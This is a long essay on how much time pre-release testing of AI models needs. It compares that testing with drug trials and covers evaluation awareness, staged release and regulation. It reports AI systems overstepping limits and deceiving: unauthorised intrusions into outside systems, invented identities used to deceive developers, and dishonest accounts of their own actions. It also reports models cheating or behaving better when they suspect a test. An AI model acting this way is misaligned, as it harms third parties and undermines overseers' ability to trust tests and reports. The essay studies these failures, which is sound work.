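If the forecast is right and very powerful AI is two years away, the case for less testing is strongest for an extra safeguard whose failure could do little harm. A company might add a new monitor to its existing ones today and measure how well it works in use. If the monitor misses some bad behaviour, the company is no worse off than before, provided that staff haven't relaxed the other protections because of it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a powerful model that might cause permanent harm. A nearer deadline doesn't make the model any safer, just as it didn't make the untested drug in the earlier example any safer.

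For most tests, a short timeline is a better reason to start earlier than to shorten the test. If a laboratory study takes longer than the gap between two models, its results arrive after the company has moved to a newer model. Researchers can recruit participants and agree on methods before the model exists, as the Ugandan teams did before the next Ebola outbreak. Developers can test unfinished versions, as Hobbhahn suggests, and OpenAI said in August that it was introducing safeguards earlier in development. But an unfinished model may lack abilities that the final one has, so an early test can't replace a final check.

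The argument for a halt is strongest when a mistake would be permanent and no adequate test can finish in time, however early it starts. It also depends on whether other developers would stop. If they wouldn't, a company has to weigh the danger its own model adds against the influence it would lose by stopping. This calculation led Anthropic to change its policy.

That calculation also affects how useful a company's tests are. If Anthropic would release a model despite a bad result because its rivals were close behind, the test can't change that decision, just as a trial has no value for patients if doctors would prescribe the drug regardless. The test can still help staff choose safeguards and warn the public. But preventing the release would require someone else who could act on the result, such as a regulator that could block dangerous models from any developer.

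## What has happened to the time spent testing AI models?

Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. One of them told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. In April 2025 the newspaper reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that staff and outside groups now had just days to test OpenAI's newest models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), OpenAI was racing to stay ahead of rivals, including new Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

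The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints. OpenAI had promised to test what its models could do if someone retrained them for a harmful purpose, such as making a biological weapon. Those tests need special data and outside experts, and the company had reportedly run them only on older, weaker models. OpenAI also tested "checkpoints", or unfinished versions of a model, which a former employee called bad practice.

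OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. It said there was no agreed standard for the retraining tests, and that it followed best practice and was open about its methods. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation is a good answer to the complaint about time if the automated tests check for the same dangers, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But it doesn't answer the complaint about retraining, because nobody learns anything about the newer models unless someone runs the tests on them.

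### Outside testers in 2026

In July 2026, some outside testers said they had days to study a model, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they can lose access before the testing period ends.

Good tests have also become expensive. A company asked Chris Canal, who runs the testing firm EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular hacking test. The harder version requires software flaws that nobody has published. Canal said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

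Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says these problems arise because developers give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. That makes it hard for testers to demand another month of testing.

Longer testing would not solve every problem, as METR found with Claude Mythos 5 in June. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so METR could not use the tasks to find that limit. METR needed harder tasks, which people can write before a new model arrives.

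METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR could learn much more this way than from ten days of its own tests, but it had to rely on the company for most of the evidence.

### A month for the government, at most

In an order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked officials to design a voluntary system for the government to test AI models. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers could give the government access to their most capable models for "up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. The order rules out using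 the system as a licence.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that officials had considered a 90-day review, and suggests that companies may find it hard to refuse in practice. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump withdrew an earlier version of the order over worries that it would make American AI companies less competitive.

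There is also a safety argument for keeping the wait short. The trusted partners are supposed to use the models to protect hospitals, banks and other vital services from hackers. Each extra week of testing delays that protection, just as a vaccine trial delays a vaccine.

To estimate what a short test could miss, suppose testers take two months on average to find a particular dangerous capability, and are equally likely to find it on any day.

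| Time with the model | Example | Chance of finding the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | GPT-4 | 95% |
| 30 days | Maximum under the US order | 39% |
| 2 weeks | METR's access to Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| 5 days | "Days", as reported in 2025 | 8% |

The two-month average is an assumption, prompted by the GPT-4 tester's account. OpenAI's reply could be right. If automation lets testers do 20 times as much in a day, the same calculation gives five days of testing an 81% chance of finding the capability. A developer could check whether automation helps that much by hiding a known capability in a model and timing how long testers take to find it with and without automation.

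### Which failures came from haste?

It is hard to find a serious AI failure that a longer test before release would have prevented. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, and a longer test would only have given them more time to do it. A more secure test environment and closer monitoring would have been more useful.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research concluded that release to the public is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model can already do damage during training or internal tests. Chan agreed that earlier testing and tighter containment would help, but warned that something much smarter than its builders is hard to contain securely.

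Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. Someone could have checked before each test whether the connection was closed, which should take minutes.

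The faulty connection does not fully excuse the models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticism from Nathan Calvin, who points out that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better.

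Haste caused one mistake in the investigation. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test records. It announced three incidents on 30 July, but the search had missed some records. In August, staff found a fourth incident, dating from January, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The quick search was still defensible, since it revealed three incidents early and staff followed it with a slower one.

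Another failure came from a lack of checking over a long period. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen its models for dangerous use. The company had not noticed the gap, and it raised its estimate for that period of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A gap this long calls for regular checks after release more than for an extra fortnight of testing beforehand.

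GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the most likely case of a problem that earlier testing could have caught. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. For example, it had invented identities to deceive software developers. People were already using the model when the report appeared. If OpenAI learned of the attacks only then, earlier testing would have given it the chance to fix this behaviour before release. But the attacks were simulated, and the model often seemed to detect that.

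The small number of known cases is only mildly reassuring. If testers miss a dangerous capability, nobody finds out until someone uses it, and most of these models have been on sale for only a few months.

### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's reviewers assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

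An argument from limited capabilities can be sound, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect even if it would try to. But developers are trying to remove those limits with each new model, while good safeguards might keep working. The tests that reveal the limits are also becoming less useful. In the same report, Anthropic's best tests of automated AI research could no longer distinguish between strong models, because the models scored too close to the maximum.

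Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. After seeing some examples that the company had withheld from the public report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut passages, but did neither.

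METR had much more access for a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

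This second review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. By then Anthropic had moved on to newer models. The company was developing AI twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At that speed, a four-month review is as far behind as an eight-month one would have been the year before. Reviewers can still learn how good a company's methods are, but any warning about a particular model arrives late.

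### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests. One measured whether the model stayed within the actions users had authorised, and the other whether it gave an honest account of what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

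These tests were worth running because the result changed what OpenAI did. The company was releasing models very quickly, with GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more models a week before the cancellation. Evidently, a company in such a hurry can still act on a bad result. But as with the antibody tests of 2020, a short check that is enough to reject a bad product may not be enough to approve a good one.

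In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson welcomed the decision but argued that OpenAI should not be the one to make it. His main reason was financial. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and the news broke the day before OpenAI's developer conference. A rival with less money to spare, or less concern for safety, might have released the model anyway. Jackson also had little trust in OpenAI's openness, because its agents had accessed Australian government medical data and the company apparently took weeks to tell officials.

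In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that people were debating whether to release it. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought governments needed to set enforceable limits and that slowing down was beside the point.

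Jackson's argument is persuasive, even though a company knows its own model best and a government could take months to reach the decision that OpenAI made itself. Barez also warned that companies might capture the rules for their own benefit. But one cancellation is weak evidence of what companies do when a result is less clear or a delay costs more. And although the public hears about models that a company withholds, it may never hear about a poor result that managers decided to overlook.

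OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the faults. Barez pointed out that training a model to do better on the test where a problem appeared may not fix the cause, so OpenAI would need evidence from other tests as well.

### An experiment with people in a race

OpenAI held back a model while its rivals carried on. To see how people choose between speed and safety in a race, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers online, each playing a company that was developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more money straight away:

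| Earnings for the round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, or split it if there was a tie. But any player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

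These rules give players an incentive to choose Unsafe once. If a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe, a rival who chooses Unsafe just once wins the prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback even in the riskiest version. The rival can expect to earn about 99, whereas two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each.

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 338 players. Neither of the predictions they registered in advance was correct. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and players who liked risk in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often.

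The clearest of the other patterns they looked for was that players copied each other. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it in the next round were nearly twice as high. Players who were behind were also more likely to choose Unsafe, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded players' first choices. After a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not seem to make that player more careful.

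Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found these patterns only after their predictions had failed and that the patterns don't prove cause and effect. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would be more careful without one. Real races also last longer and involve more companies, regulators and reputations.

The rules also encouraged players who were behind to choose Unsafe. Setbacks happened only to players who won or tied, so someone who was losing anyway risked nothing. A real AI developer in second place, however, could cause an accident that harms everyone, including itself. The copying is more relevant to real companies, since Anthropic cited careless rivals when it dropped its promise to pause. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest making safety work easier for rivals to see and verify, so that companies have less reason to assume the worst of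 each other.

### How cutting corners becomes normal

Companies can also become less careful without anyone choosing to take a risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and called this process the "normalization of deviance". People break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions breaking it becomes normal practice. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are at risk of the same thing.

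Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came home safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. On 27 January 1986, engineers from the company that made the boosters argued against launching the next morning because the seals might fail in the cold. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to show that it was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

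The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but by the rule of three, the risk on each flight could still have been as high as 1 in 8.

Barkett and colleagues also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Boeing first designed the software for rare situations, then gave it more power and made it depend on a single sensor. Somebody judged each change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

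Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions at AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, and each release that causes no disaster makes the next one easier to approve. Safety teams may find a problem but lack the authority to stop a release. Developers also write their own safety policies and run most of the tests. Short testing times would fit this pattern, because when a model tested for a week causes no visible harm, a week seems long enough.

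Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their argument, writing that "consistency is not proof". They chose three famous disasters, which can show how organisations drift towards failure but not how often that drift ends in failure. An engineer can measure a damaged seal, but it may be unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI companies also discuss their own dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

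A company may also relax a rule because it has learned that the rule was pointless. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking what prompts companies to revise their safety policies. A company's revisions should follow new evidence about safety if it is learning, and its competitors' moves if its standards are slipping. Nobody has yet checked this systematically, and single cases can be hard to classify. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it blamed competition but also said that its old thresholds had proved too vague.

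## Which AI tests can be shortened?

An AI test can take a long time for several reasons. Testers may have thousands of questions to put to the model, or may be waiting for the developer to give them access. In a study with people, volunteers may need weeks to learn a skill, and some harms appear only after months of use. A developer in a hurry can fairly easily reduce the time spent on questions and waiting for access, but it can do much less about the time people take to learn or harms take to appear.

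### Question sets and attack tests

Automated question sets are the easiest tests to speed up. A developer that spreads 10,000 questions over ten times as many computers gets the same answers in about a tenth of the time. Writing good questions takes longer, but people can do it before the model exists. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been building harder and harder hacking tests since 2023, as it explains in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

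Developers can also run these tests on unfinished versions during training, as long as they repeat them on the final model. A month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version, which completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. It completed the harder one, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

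AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that two models then exceeded that trend. When abilities change this quickly, repeating a short test often is better than running a long one once.

Attack tests, in which experts try to get past a model's safeguards, depend more on human ingenuity. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Better safeguards therefore need longer tests. Suppose the average time rose from 10 minutes to nearly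 seven hours. If experts are equally likely to succeed at any moment, a six-hour session would find nothing about 40% of the time, and the developer might take that as proof of a strong safeguard. Several teams working at once could finish sooner, provided they try different approaches.

People still need time to check what happened in an automated test. UK AISI reports that it once set up a hacking test wrongly, so no model could solve it. The score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure, but the model being tested had tried to cheat by running code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

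Making a test safe also takes time. In July 2026, during another AISI hacking test, AI agents with internet access took action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It could resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers can build such controls after testing one model and before testing the next, so the controls need not make each test much longer.

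Much of the delay for outside testers is waiting time, which a developer could reduce without weakening the test by signing contracts, setting up accounts and raising the cap on testers' use while the model is still in training. Terms for outside testers may be improving. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to review Anthropic's risk report before the company announced fuller access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

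### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Developers worry that a chatbot could help someone without training to make a biological weapon. Models do very well on written biology tests, but someone who gets good answers from one may still be clumsy in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with the practical work.

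The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no other instructions, and they had to choose their own materials. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

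| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no clear difference to the main result, but the trial was too small to rule one out. The figures are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to increasing it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting doubled odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group.

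The results showed signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

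Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a beginner learns more about handling cells from watching someone do it. People in the AI group lost confidence in AI's usefulness between the second week and the eighth. A two-week study would have recorded their early confidence and probably very few finished tasks.

Cutting the eight weeks would therefore have weakened an already weak trial. Adding volunteers would cost more but take little extra time, since 640 people can work simultaneously if there are enough laboratories. There may be more time to save after the trial. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the report appeared nearly six months later, on 18 February 2026. Some of that time presumably went on analysis, and an advisory board had to weigh the risks of publishing.

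### What an old result says about a new model

Anthropic complains that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. In this trial, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left.

How long a result stays useful depends on what the researchers found. If the models of mid-2025 had clearly helped beginners, stronger models probably would too, and developers could have acted on the result at once. But a finding that AI gives little help goes out of date when a better model appears. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer tools make fewer mistakes in biology and people are getting better at using them. The upper limit of 2.6 times therefore can't be relied on for a model released in late 2026.

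Other findings from the trial stay useful for longer. A new AI model does not change how beginners fare without AI, so the 6.6% can still serve as a baseline for planning the next trial. The trial also suggests that written tests can exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner. A test score is a surrogate endpoint, and researchers need to know how well it predicts success in the laboratory. One trial isn't enough to establish that relationship, but after several, they might be able to estimate a new model's effect from a quick test, much as regulators approve updated COVID-19 vaccines based on immune responses.

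Researchers could also keep a trial running. With a protocol agreed in advance, as in Uganda's Ebola trial, they could assign new volunteers to each model as it came out. They would still need several weeks per model, but would not have to raise money, find a laboratory or seek ethical approval each time.

### When a model suspects a test

Some tests would be unreliable even with much more time. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, AISI found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that considers this may not behave differently as a result, and researchers have found effects in both directions.

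Some models behave better when the prompt suggests they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

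*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, shows a similar pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion that it was being tested, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not be the cause of this difference, since an obviously dangerous instruction might make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results a great deal, and a true description moved them in the opposite direction from a false one. Testers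 therefore can't assume that every model behaves a little worse in real use than in tests.

Running a test for longer doesn't remove the error that arises when a model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing. Testers would then see the harm in only about 1 of every 25,000 tasks. A year of testing might give a more precise estimate than a week would, but it would still be about 25 times too low. Similarly, enrolling more patients in a pain trial doesn't remove the bias that arises when patients know whether they are getting the drug.

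Testers also can't rely on discarding the runs in which a model mentions its suspicion, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. In AISI's tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72%) and disclosed this more often (11%).

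Better tests would help more than longer ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognise a particular test, and testers could use this method before a new model arrives. Researchers can also alter a model's thoughts about being tested and see what changes. When OpenAI and Apollo Research did this, suppressing such thoughts led to more covert misbehaviour and adding them led to less, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026).

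These methods are not yet routine. Anthropic reported that 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit's results for this effect. More staff might invent a reliable method sooner, but nobody can say how long it will take.

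A bad result can still be useful, even if the model thought it was in a simulation. After AISI's July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test. Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. If testers had accepted the model's explanation, they would have dismissed a real attack as harmless.

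### Harms that build up over months

Each of a chatbot's answers may be harmless, while a person who talks to it every evening gradually stops seeing friends. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that tests before release can't detect harms like this, because dependence and loss of skill build up over months. Recruiting more people for a one-week test wouldn't help, just as a larger two-year trial of Dengvaxia wouldn't have shown what happened in the third year.

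The number of people at risk could be large. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. About a fifth of those users spent at least as much time with AI as with friends. But the survey does not show that the companions caused loneliness, since lonely teenagers may be more likely to use them.

Researchers need a comparison group to separate the two. A company could offer a new companion feature to a random half of willing users, ask both halves about sleep, friendships and mood over the next six months, and then give the feature to the rest. For an AI tutor or coding assistant, researchers could check whether people can still do the work without it. The model would probably change during the study, so the result would apply to the service and not to one version. Parents deciding whether to allow a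 companion app may care more about the service.

Holding back every chatbot for a year to run such studies would be hard to justify, since most people would lose a useful tool. Postponing the study until after release is more reasonable, but only if somebody then carries it out. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release, and health tools face stricter rules than ordinary chatbots. A developer that wants to release first should at least have the survey, comparison group and money ready on the day of release.

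### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group and watches what happens before letting more people use it. This is a form of post-release monitoring that exposes fewer people to an unknown danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are still necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends staged release, live monitoring, plans for handling incidents and repeated decisions about whether a model may stay in use.

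Staged release works well for harms that appear quickly and that the developer can stop. Suppose a model seriously harms 1 in 10,000 users. If 30,000 people use it in the first stage, about three will be harmed on average, and there is a 95% chance of at least one case. Releasing it to 100 million people at once would harm about 10,000. Staged release prevents those further harms only if somebody notices the early cases and managers are willing to withdraw the model.

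The first users also need to resemble the later ones. The partners that received Mythos Preview for defensive security work can learn how well it repairs software, but not how a criminal or an unhappy teenager would use it.

A rival's release can also limit what a company gains by going slowly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. If the sceptics are right about GPT-5.5's abilities, defenders keep their head start only until a similar model becomes widely available.

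Staged release fails if a developer publishes a model's weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, describes Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that an American company sold in 1937 after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a deadly chemical used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, and they retrieved the 234 gallons that remained, but more than 100 people died. Nobody could recall published weights in this way, because people can copy them freely, remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer can't see it.

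A developer can reduce this risk by offering the model as an online service for some months before publishing the weights, but it can't take the model back after publication. Publishing the weights does help testing in one way, because outsiders can then study the model for as long as they like without asking permission. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), for example, describes experiments on 37 open models.

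A staged release also starts too late to prevent harm inside the company that builds the model. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that its models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment when used inside the company than outside it.

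A company can apply the same idea internally by letting a few employees use a new model without access to important systems, then expanding its use after checking the records. Anthropic reviews its models before staff begin using them. Starting with limited use would catch many faults early, but it wouldn't help if the first serious failure was permanent.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

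A drug stays the same throughout its trial, but an AI developer may replace its model before a study ends. The immune response to an updated vaccine can show whether earlier trial results still apply, but AI testers have no accepted equivalent for a new model. They can repeat the quick tests on the new version and redo the slow ones if those results change a lot, but they may miss a change that the quick tests don't measure.

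Medicine and AI also differ in who judges the evidence. A drug company must persuade the FDA before it sells a medicine in the United States, but an AI developer generally judges its own evidence. *Certified Safe* proposes to change this with a process based mainly on US aircraft certification. A regulator would have to authorise any very large training run before it began. While the model was training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and could release the model only if the results met the requirements.

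Much of this process would overlap with training, so it might add less delay than people fear. *Certified Safe* also expects few models to need approval, because only a few companies can afford to train them. But it acknowledges that a company might secretly use an unapproved model internally, and that regulators don't yet know how to write a complete list of requirements or design a reliable experiment for each. If a model could recognise the tests used to approve it, the public might trust it too much.

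Drug regulation took decades to develop. After the 1937 disaster, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. Congress tripled that time and required trials of effectiveness only in 1962, after another tragedy, thalidomide. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years can't count on learning this gradually. *Certified Safe* recommends improving tests now, so they are ready if a government wants to require them.

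The biggest difference between medicine and AI is that one AI failure might permanently harm people who never used the model. In a drug trial, the risk falls mainly on volunteers, and doctors can stop the trial after the first few are hurt. Many AI failures, including bad medical advice, also mainly affect users and can be stopped after the first few cases. But if a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, withdrawing the model would not stop the virus from spreading.

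Counting failures is a poor way to judge the risk of a catastrophe. By the rule of three, after 30,000 test runs without a disaster, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 per run. Doctors might accept that for a side effect of a useful drug, but it would be far too high for a catastrophe if people used the model millions of times a day. A developer would need a convincing argument that the model can't cause the catastrophe or that its safeguards would prevent it, just as the Manhattan Project's physicists needed a convincing argument that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Outside experts can start checking much of that argument while the model is still in training, but they need enough time before release to look for mistakes in the final version.
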